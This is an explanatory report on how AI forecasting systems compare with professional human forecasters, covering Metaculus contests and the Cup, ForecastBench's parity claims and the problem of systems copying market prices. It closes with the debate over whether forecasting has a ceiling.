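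Metaculus argues that forecasting is an unusually good test of AI because a model can't have learned the answers in training, since nobody knows them yet, and question writers can keep making the test harder. Metaculus also has a practical reason for running the contests. In its launch announcement, Metaculus (2026), chief executive Deger Turan said AI was improving fast enough that people should prepare for it to overtake the professionals. Ben Wilson, who runs much of the research, added that people need to know when they can rely on AI forecasts.

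The announcement projected that AI models would pass the Metaculus community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. These dates came from extending the trend for simple bots that use one standard prompt. In May 2026, Metaculus estimated that the best of these bots trailed the professionals by about 16 points per question. Developers' own bots were already much closer to the professionals.

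Metaculus has since moved from testing AI forecasters to offering one. In a December 2026 livestream, its director of product, Sylvain Chevalier, demonstrated Autocast, a tool that forecasts almost any question a user types in. The questions included the chance of a war between the US and China. The livestream accompanies Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

### How the contest works

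The spring 2026 contest ran from 7 January to 15 April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. One question was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March, and another was what the average US gasoline price would be in April. Metaculus released a new question every two hours, day and night, and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer.

The ten professionals answered a random sample of about 100 of these questions. They had three days for each one, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half, so both sides could use nearly the same news. Metaculus hid each side's forecasts from the other, but the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments.

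Metaculus then formed a team from the ten bots with the highest total scores on the 198 questions not used for the comparison with the professionals. With 173 bots in the contest, a few would do well on any hundred questions by luck, so choosing the team by its scores on the comparison questions would have made it look better than it was. Metaculus had chosen the professionals for their past records on the platform, so their selection didn't depend on the comparison questions either.

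For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales those medians to add up to 100%. For numerical questions, it averages the members' probability curves. It then gives the bot team a head-to-head score against the professional team.

Numerical questions needed special rules. Some developers noticed when an answer had to be a whole number, such as the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers. This raised the bots' scores without any better knowledge of Airbus. People who draw a curve on the website can't easily do the same. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removes the advantage. Its software also rejects the very worst numerical forecasts instead of scoring them, which benefits the bots.

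The professionals can use AI tools for their research, so the contest doesn't compare AI with unaided people. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant using GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24% to 28%. The professionals, who are much more skilled, may gain less. When Metaculus asked some of them why they had improved, they credited learning to work as a team more than AI.

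### The scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the bot team's average score in each contest. A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column covers only yes/no questions, which were the only kind in the 2024 contests.

| Contest | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Yes/no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | −8.9 |
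| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −2.51 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | – |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The summer interval is calculated from his p-value and assumes about 100 shared questions. Metaculus also ran a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its comparisons with professionals do not include that season.

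On a yes/no question, the score can be turned back into a ratio of probabilities:

bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened = e^(score/100)

A score of −20 gives a ratio of 0.82, and −1.25 gives 0.99. If the professionals put 80% on what happened, a bot team scoring −20 put about 65% on it, and a team scoring −1.25 put 79% on it. The overall averages also include other kinds of question, so the last column is a better guide to yes/no forecasts. Using that column, and again assuming the professionals put 80% on what happened, the bots would have put 69% on it in the second quarter of 2025 and 78% in spring 2026.

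The bots seemed to get worse in early 2025, even though language models were improving. New kinds of question explain much of the apparent decline. Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions that quarter, and Wilson and Bash report that the bot team scored −37.5 on the 24 multiple-choice questions. These were a quarter of all the questions but accounted for more than half of the professionals' total lead. On yes/no questions the bots did about as well as before.

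Metaculus entered a simple GPT-4o bot in every contest, and its rank gives a rough idea of how the other bots changed. It finished 4th of 55 in the first tournament and 82nd of 96 in the fourth, so the other bots had probably become much stronger. But ranks are noisy because new entrants can change them, and a similar bot based on Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 fell less steadily. The professionals may also have improved, so the gap between them and the bots could have stayed the same or grown even if the bots got better.

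By spring 2026 the bots had clearly closed most of their gap with the professionals. The intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots did worst, were about half as common in the spring comparison, but this made little difference. With the spring mix of questions, the bots' 2025 scores would have averaged about −18.7 instead of −20.0.

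The largest known improvement since the start of 2025 was on multiple-choice questions, where the bots' score rose from −37.5 to −5.02. On numerical questions, it rose from −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025 to 3.47 in spring 2026, so the bots beat the professionals on those questions. Metaculus warns against putting much weight on these results because the spring comparison had only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones.

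Newer models probably explain part of the improvement. In the spring survey of developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model for their final forecasts. Models also did better with more time to reason. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning settings, and all eight did better at the higher setting. The same kind of comparison had given mixed results a year earlier.

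### Why the 2026 results don't establish a tie

The professionals led by 1.25 points in spring, with a p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally good, the professionals would lead by at least that much in about a quarter of such contests. But a 1.25-point lead would be just as likely if the professionals' true lead were 2.5 points, since 1.25 is halfway between 0 and 2.5.

If the average difference and the variation between questions stayed the same, the interval wouldn't exclude zero until the teams had answered about 800 questions. At roughly 100 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that would take nearly three years, and the bots would have changed by then.

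The summer result looks even closer to a tie, with an average difference nearer zero, but its interval is wider, apparently because the teams' scores varied more from question to question. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for summer. The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided and would be about 0.49 if two-sided. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on spring because it is more precise, gives the professionals a lead of about 1 point, with an interval from a 4.1-point lead to a 2.1-point deficit.

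The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. This can happen when one side makes bolder forecasts. If the professionals give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 10%, the professionals win by about 5 points when it doesn't happen, and the bots win by about 69 when it does. If such events happen 7% of the time, the professionals win 93 questions out of 100, but the two sides' total scores are almost equal.

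Metaculus didn't publish the spring result until 2 September 2026, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). Until then, its latest comparison with professionals was from mid-2025, so in July Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* still cited Metaculus as reporting that professionals led "by a large margin", which was already out of date. Good Judgment also objected that the contests use only short-term questions, and this objection still holds. The spring questions all resolved by May, so the scores give little evidence about forecasts that look several years ahead.

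### Why individual professionals still ranked above the bots

The professionals look stronger in a ranking of individuals than in the comparison between teams. In both 2025 contests, all ten scored higher than every bot. In spring 2026 nine of the ten did, and two bots beat the tenth. In summer 2026 only four professionals finished above every bot, though the field had grown to 274 bots, so more of them could rank highly by luck.

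One likely reason for the difference is that the professionals share information before they submit their forecasts. Each forecast already reflects some of what the others found, so combining them adds less. The bots answer separately, so combining their forecasts cancels more of their individual mistakes. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Because the professionals share information, they also tend to be right or wrong together, so their nine high places aren't independent results.

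Ranking by total score also penalizes bots that miss questions. One of Preseen's two bots answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions. It averaged 23.2 points per question, a higher average than six of the professionals had, but finished 15th. Metaculus uses totals because a bot with few answers may have been lucky, and the interval around this bot's average ran from 11 to 35. Totals also reward reliability, which a customer would care about, and most of the professionals answered every question.

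The summer results show how much weak bots can hurt a team. The ten-bot team scored −0.26, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, which is like putting 71% on an outcome when the professionals put 80% on it. If ten strong bots say 80% and 20 weak ones say 60%, the median is 60%, the same as it would be without the strong bots.

Many of the weaker bots probably also make the same mistakes, and combining their forecasts can't cancel these out. Metaculus entered about 65 simple bots of its own in the spring contest, all with the same prompt and most with the same news service.

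### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can compete with ordinary users in the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for people, but they can't win prizes. Participants forecast about fifty questions over four months and can change their forecasts at any time. They earn the most points by being close to the right answer for the longest time.

Bots had some success in the cup before any came near the top. In the first quarter of 2025, a simple Metaculus bot using OpenAI's o1 finished 25th of 617. It would have finished 34th without the points from one question, which asked how highly Metaculus's own bots would rank. The bot forecast its own performance much better than the human participants did.

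Placing in the top few percent is also easier than it sounds, because many participants answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 cup, a simple bot using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished 33rd out of 1,130. It would still have ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which would have put it in the lower half.

More elaborate bots did much better. In the same cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's bot came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, luck mattered so much that people and AI were effectively level. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places on 20 August, during the summer cup, including first, fourth and fifth. He had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thought they were close.

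On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, and other bots came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, who lives in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It finished ahead of bots from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. FutureSearch, which came fifth, had not been in the top five on 20 August.

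The cup is a weak test of which forecaster is best. In the spring team contest, the professionals' individual averages had margins of error of about 6 to 8 points on nearly 100 questions. With fifty questions, similar margins would be about 8 to 11 points, more than the 6.7 points between the best and worst professionals. This is only a rough guide because the cup uses a somewhat different score. But whoever finishes first among several hundred participants is lucky as well as good, and a repeat with new questions could easily have a different winner.

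The cup tests whether bots keep their forecasts up to date for months, which the team contest can't do because it scores one forecast at a fixed time. Frequent updating probably favors programs, which can check the news on all fifty questions every day. Participants can also see the Community Prediction after Metaculus reveals it, so a bot may benefit from human forecasts, which the team contest prevents. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world.

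The team contest is better for comparing AI with top human forecasters. It has about twice as many shared questions, a fixed group of skilled professionals and a margin of error for the difference between the teams. But it compares groups, so a customer can't use it to predict how well a particular bot would do.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, claims that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, and cites the cup as support. The results from both contests are consistent with rough equality but don't establish that AI is better, since the professionals finished slightly ahead of the bot team in the same season that a bot won the cup.

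### What people still do at Metaculus

People still write the questions for the main contests. Metaculus says its writers have years of experience with questions that matter to decision-makers, and it takes some of the contest questions from its main site. A good question needs rules that settle the answer even if events unfold unexpectedly. In spring, Metaculus had to drop one of the 100 questions given to the professionals because it was worded too ambiguously to resolve.

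Software writes and resolves the questions in MiniBench. It produces about 60 every two weeks, or roughly 1,560 a year, compared with 900 to 1,500 in the three main tournaments. AI may therefore have taken over more of the question writing than is apparent from the main tournaments alone, although MiniBench is new work and Metaculus designed it mainly for testing bots.

Human participation didn't obviously fall while the bots were catching up. The cup had 551 entrants in summer 2025, 539 in fall 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026. The number who answered more than three quarters of the questions changed much less, from 51 to 42 to 54. Most of the growth came from people who made only a few forecasts. Three cups are too few to show a lasting trend.

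The community's combined forecast is also still useful. In early 2025 it beat a team of bots by 4.8 points on 27 cup questions, though Wilson and Bash considered this weak evidence because there were so few questions. By May 2026, simple bots were close to matching the community, but its forecast would still be useful if they did, especially if bots and the community make different mistakes.

In September 2026 Metaculus's website still offered clients the services of its human Pro Forecasters, as well as private versions of the platform and custom tournaments. But much of its prize money now goes to bot tournaments. The summer bot tournament offered $50,000, while people in that season's cup shared $5,000.

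## ForecastBench and the claim that AI matches superforecasters

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters, compares new AI systems with superforecasters who answered a single set of questions in July 2024. In Metaculus's contests, by contrast, bots and professionals answer the same questions at almost the same time. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. The latest systems had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the claim depends on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty.

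### How the benchmark works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the leaks that affect backtests by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Every night its software collects questions from nine websites and databases and uses a small language model to filter out poor ones. Every two weeks it draws a new set for AI developers, who originally had 24 hours to submit forecasts.

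The current sets have 500 questions, half of them "dataset questions". Software generates these by filling in templates with data from regularly updated sources, such as conflict records, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Forecasters give a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

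The other half are "market questions", which the institute takes from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a platform run by RAND. One was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute averages a forecaster's Brier scores separately for each type of question and gives the two averages equal weight.

For the human comparison, the institute drew 200 questions in July 2024. It recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent about an hour on 20 of them. It also recruited 39 superforecasters and gave them nine days. Each superforecaster first answered 20 questions alone. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. The institute scores each group's median forecast. The superforecaster median was based on an average of eight answers per question, and sometimes on only three.

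On these shared questions, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the public 0.121 and the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The model had access to the market prices, and its best score without them was 0.136. This remains the only round in which superforecasters and AI answered the same ForecastBench questions.

In October 2025 the institute split its ranking in two. The baseline leaderboard tests language models without search tools or market prices, to show how much the models themselves improve. On the tournament leaderboard, developers can use any scaffold, and forecasters see each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. The claims about superforecasters come from the tournament leaderboard.

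### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The institute adjusts for difficulty by estimating how hard each question was and subtracting that estimate from the forecaster's score on it. For a market question, the estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due.

Dominus reconstructed the calculation from the institute's public code and data. He found that 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. They averaged 0.0830 on these questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Suppose a bot averages 0.0700 on a later set of questions and the market averages 0.0770. The bot has the better raw score, but it beat the market by only 0.0070, so the superforecasters rank higher. The institute then adds the average difficulty of all market questions to everyone's score, which makes the results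 look like ordinary Brier scores without changing the order.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from forecasters who answered more than one set. Suppose an older model scores 0.15 on the 2024 questions and 0.12 on the 2026 questions. If its ability hasn't changed, the later questions were easier by 0.03, and a new system that scores 0.10 on them would have scored about 0.13 on the 2024 questions. In practice, the comparison may use a chain of several models, each of which answered some of the same questions as the next.

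This adjustment only works if the older model's ability is constant. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so its forecasts may get worse even if the questions are no harder. The adjustment would then overstate both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of newer systems. To limit this, the institute stops using models to estimate difficulty more than a year after their training data ends.

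Market questions need a similar assumption about traders. If traders have become more accurate since 2024, newer systems face a tougher comparison than the superforecasters did. The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on hard and easy questions, but Dominus found that forecasters do relatively better when the market is uncertain. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179, so this problem doesn't seem to have affected the comparison with AI much.

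### From a clear lead to parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020. The median member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The statistician Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The institute's trend line was closer to Cowen's estimate.

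| Published | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap | Projected parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 | November 2026 |
| January 2026 | about 0.085 | 0.102 | 0.017 | November 2026 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 | March 2027 |

The superforecasters' score rose even though their forecasts never changed, probably because the institute adds back the average difficulty of the questions, which changes as more of them resolve. The gap between the two scores is therefore more informative than either score.

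By January, outside developers had taken the top AI places. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the remaining gap was worth about a year of progress in language models. The projected dates for closing it were very uncertain. January's 95% interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027, and by March the central estimate had moved four months later, although the gap had not changed. The institute fitted a straight line to a few leading models over about two years.

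AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. According to Dominus, Cassi's system overtook them on market questions on 29 June. The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. It considered the market result especially important. Dataset questions suit language models because looking up a lot of data helps to answer them, while market questions more often require judgment about one-off events.

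The institute's one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's entry. As with Metaculus's 2026 results, none of these figures rules out a real difference, and the lower ones are weaker support for parity.

The institute described the results as more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI outperforming them. It also warned that the rankings might change as more questions resolved, and that its comparison with the 2024 superforecasters was becoming less reliable.

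Parity came eight months earlier than the central estimate made in March, though well within the 95% interval. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the March projection was for when AI's trend line would reach the superforecasters' score, while parity, as announced in July, meant only that the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The institute's preliminary leaderboard is more favorable to AI but is weaker evidence of forecasting ability. It covers only dataset questions and usually adds a system about ten days after the system submits forecasts, compared with 50 days for the tournament leaderboard. In July, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, and the top three were from the company Torchcast. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to be ahead of superforecasters on a ForecastBench leaderboard without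 having been scored on any market questions.

### A human baseline from 2024

A week after the announcement, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who had forecast once, two years earlier. It added that those people had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work.

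The superforecasters spent roughly half of the nine days in a group stage, so the complaint that they worked alone is overstated. But they didn't revise their forecasts over the following months, as they might for a client. The difficulty adjustment can't correct for this because it accounts for changes in the questions, not in how people forecast. Superforecasters may also have improved since 2024, for instance by using language models for research. The July result is therefore evidence that AI has reached the level superforecasters achieved in a short exercise in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about how AI compares with a well-run team today.

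The small number of questions also makes the superforecasters' score imprecise. On the 57 resolved market questions, the 95% interval for their adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. AI systems can answer thousands of new questions, but this won't make the human score more precise. Cassi's adjusted score on market questions was −0.0220, only 0.0047 better than the superforecasters', which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the human score alone.

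The institute responded by promising a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. It does not appear to have published results from that round by early December. So when Astral Codex Ten wrote in November that AI equals or beats top humans on ForecastBench, the human forecasts in that comparison still dated from July 2024.

Good Judgment doubts that another round like the first would help much. It wants an ongoing contest in which both sides update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the topics. This would better test the service Good Judgment sells, but it would address a somewhat different question. An AI program that checks the news every hour might gain more from frequent updating than people do.

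### What superforecasters had predicted about the benchmark

Good Judgment and the institute had argued about ForecastBench earlier in the year. In February 2026 the institute published its expert panel's forecasts of when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on the benchmark. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

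Good Judgment complained that the post left out what many of these forecasters thought an AI win would mean. According to the full report, many thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitical judgment. Others pointed to the 2024 baseline and the number of AI systems tested. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

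The blog post mentioned that the significance of the achievement was debated, and Good Judgment didn't dispute the dates. Good Judgment's complaint is reasonable as a point about emphasis. A superforecaster can expect AI to win early because AI is improving or because the test favors it, and "bullish" describes only the first view.

At the time, Good Judgment could still cite a large human lead on market questions. Superforecasters scored 0.040 and the nearest AI scored 0.059 (Good Judgment printed these as 0.40 and 0.59). Cassi passed the superforecasters within months.

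### A crowd of people and a single model

One objection is that ForecastBench was unfair to AI. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the benchmark compared one language model with the median of a crowd. Crowds are usually more accurate than their individual members, so the reader suggested comparing one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

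In 2024, Karger and colleagues pooled nine forecasts per question from three models, but none of the pooled forecasts reached the top ten. By 2026, the objection that single models were being compared with a group of people was much weaker, because the leading systems already combined many forecasts. xAI took the average of eight runs for each question, and an average of eight superforecasters had answered each question. The two groups aren't equivalent, though, because eight runs of one model probably share more mistakes than eight people do.

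The objection still matters to someone choosing between an AI system and a single human forecaster. If a system is as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, it is probably more accurate than a typical member working alone. The institute's parity claim doesn't cover this comparison.

### Which questions the benchmark leaves out

ForecastBench has used only yes/no questions, so it doesn't test forecasts of how many seats a party will win or the likely range of inflation. Bastani and colleagues listed this as a limitation in October 2025, and the institute has promised questions about ranges of outcomes. The restriction may not help AI, since Metaculus's bots slightly outscored the professionals on numerical questions in spring 2026.

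Good Judgment's objection to the choice of topics is stronger. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and risks for which there is little data. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the hottest July on record. Good Judgment argues that these are really dataset questions, because sports and climate databases could answer them.

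Many market questions are also close to settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that half had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. A system can do well on such questions by predicting that very likely outcomes will happen, which is a useful skill but not worth much to a government.

Conditional forecasts are another gap. For example, a minister may want to know how a vaccine mandate would change the number of deaths, which requires forecasting deaths both with and without the mandate. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They are working on a new test and also use Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision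 and see the effect.

### Systems that copy the market price

Market prices are usually accurate, so a system given the price can get a good score by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was doing almost exactly this in 2025. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. In its reply to the parity announcement, Good Judgment complained that the institute no longer mentioned this problem and hadn't checked whether the new leaders were doing the same.

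Dominus tried to answer the question by calculating what a pure copier would score. This calculation uses the Brier Index, a scale that the institute adopted in March 2026 because squared errors are hard to interpret. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right.

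Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. On a single question, someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a score of 68 if they forecast 80%, but a score of 80 if they forecast 100%. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index.

On market questions in August 2026, a forecaster who repeated the displayed price would have scored about 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, so neither could have simply repeated that price. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than repeating the price would have.

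The institute ran its own simple models with and without market prices. Their median score was 51.5 without the prices, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with them, still worse than copying the prices. For these models, nearly all the apparent skill on market questions came from human traders. The same may not be true of Cassi's and xAI's systems, which can search for news.

The superforecasters also had the market price. One explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." The comparison between people and AI is therefore fair in this respect, but it measures how much better or worse each side's forecasts are than the market price.

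Copying is also hard to prove, because two good forecasters who read the same news will often give similar probabilities. In some anonymous entries, more than half of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price, but Dominus cautions that this doesn't show how the systems produced those forecasts.

### Whether anyone beats the market

Dominus also tested whether any forecaster had clearly beaten the market. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

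The correction is needed because some entries will look good by luck. Before the correction, Dominus found 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them had a real advantage, about two would be expected to pass an ordinary test for beating the market. Two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

Dominus argues that these two results deserve more weight than the correction allows, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who had been the benchmark's point of comparison since 2024. The institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the market ranking, so testing it on mostly the same results doesn't remove the effect of luck.

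The test was also harder than Dominus's summary suggests. Dominus says that no entry beat the price it was shown, but the calculation compares entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Using the older price would increase both forecasters' leads, though Dominus's figures don't show whether either lead would then survive the correction. The institute prefers the newer price because systems on the tournament leaderboard can look it up.

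Cassi can be as accurate as the superforecasters even if neither has clearly beaten the market. But if a liquid market already covers a question, the benchmark offers little evidence that a customer would gain accuracy by paying for either forecast instead of using the market price, which is free to see.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It finds that leading language models add almost no information to a market price, while superforecasters add at least ten times as much. The superforecaster figure comes from the same July 2024 round, so it has the same weakness as the rest of the comparison.

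Good Judgment cites a test by the Financial Times as further evidence that human forecasters remain useful. The newspaper had an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward, and the system did about as well as the market. Its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's had at one point fallen below 90%.

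One correct forecast of 100% shows very little, because an overconfident forecaster would have done equally well. The Federal Reserve holds only eight scheduled meetings a year, so even the full record contains few questions. It is still plausible, as Good Judgment argues, that a system that starts from the market price will tend to repeat the market's mistakes, such as overreacting to a bank failure.

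### Whether forecasting has a ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. On this view, much of what happens in politics is unpredictable for anyone, and good human forecasters may already be near the limit. Parity with superforecasters is consistent with their prediction, but a large and lasting AI lead would contradict it.

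In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Scott Alexander explains why he gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters. He was replying to Daniel Reeves, whose argument for a ceiling is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Reeves relies on a 2010 study he co-wrote, which found that prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was about 3% smaller for American football games and 6% smaller for film box office takings. If thousands of traders with money at stake could barely improve on simple models, there may be little more that any forecaster could predict.

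Alexander replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues try to make games unpredictable. Salary caps and player drafts keep teams evenly matched, so even very useful information reduces the error only a little. Adding the teams' past results to a model that used only which team was at home cut the error by 0.8 percentage points. Switching from the improved model to the market cut it by another 0.4 points, half as much as the gain from knowing how good the teams were.

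Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated this objection and repeated the comparison using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's advantage was still small. Alexander isn't convinced, because politics seems much more predictable than football. Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the football markets.

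That comparison shows that people have already learned to predict a good deal about politics, but not how much more they could learn to predict. To estimate that, Alexander uses three analogies and a rough scale on which Metaculus's professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improved on the best people by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models, it would score 56. If it beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats ordinary professionals, it would score 65. The third analogy is chess, where the best programs can give a top human a head start of more than two pawns and still compete. An equivalent lead in forecasting would give AI a score of about 85.

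Alexander then translates these scores into probabilities. He estimates that the three imagined AIs would have given average probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62% to events that a market put at 50% and that went on to happen.

These gains are larger than they look. Suppose a forecaster could split the questions that a market prices at 50% into two equal groups, one where events happen 64% of the time and one where they happen 36% of the time. On average, this forecaster would give about 54% to the actual outcome. Their Brier score on these questions would be 0.23 instead of the market's 0.25, an improvement as large as the superforecasters' entire lead over GPT-4.5 in October 2025. For the 62% figure, the two groups would be roughly 75% and 25%.

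The estimates are guesses, as Alexander admits. He worked out some of the reference scores roughly, with help from AI, and Samotsvety's come partly from a page where the group advertises its record. The chess analogy doesn't show that politics has as much undiscovered structure as chess. De Neufville offers a more practical reason to expect progress. Forecasting programs still make mistakes that developers should be able to fix, such as failing to read some web pages, so the programs can probably still improve. But people don't make most of these mistakes, so fixing them wouldn't show that AI can go far beyond the best human forecasters.

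Alexander and those who believe in a ceiling may disagree less than it seems. He doesn't expect miracles, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for AI being slightly better. An AI that reached only his lowest estimate could support either side, depending on what "meaningfully" means. ForecastBench's present questions are also poorly suited to finding a ceiling. If a market correctly gives an event a 97% chance, its expected Brier score is 0.029, so even a forecaster with perfect foresight could improve on it by only 0.029 on average.

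## Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and RAND: forecasting that still relies on people

Good Judgment, the Swift Centre and RAND all took up questions about AI but still relied on people to make the forecasts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters. The Swift Centre, a small British group, forecasts for AI companies and government officials. RAND, an American policy research organization, ran a public forecasting platform that has since closed. If AI now matches skilled people on ordinary questions, these organizations need to give clients other reasons to pay for human judgment, and they offer several.

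### Good Judgment's teams and their clients

Good Judgment has a network of nearly 200 professional superforecasters. Clients can commission forecasts on their own questions, buy training, or subscribe to FutureFirst, which collects the firm's forecasts, with daily updates and comments from the forecasters. A client who asks about the next US interest rate decision would get a probability for each possible outcome, such as a cut or a rise, with reasons.

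Good Judgment sells the combined judgment of a team, not access to one gifted person, a point Warren Hatch, who runs the firm, stressed in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* in 2026. He wrote that people must answer at least 100 questions on the firm's public site before it will consider certifying them as superforecasters. He also insisted that Metaculus's Pro Forecasters are a different group, so a bot that matches them hasn't matched his product. That's fair, though Good Judgment had itself cited the Pro Forecasters' lead over the bots as evidence for human forecasters.

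Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from generating questions to writing reports, and Hatch says it is building its own AI-powered tools for forecasting and generating questions. The company argues that combining superforecasters with AI works best. It says that people always take part in its client work, but gives no figures for how much of the judging they do.

Good Judgment offers only weak evidence that its people still forecast better than AI. It says language models have not equaled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small and publishes no scores. It also cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders shifted toward expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is a good example of ignoring dramatic news, but Good Judgment chose it after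 the fact, and an AI forecaster that was slow to update would have looked just as accurate.

### Superforecasters on the argument about power-seeking AI

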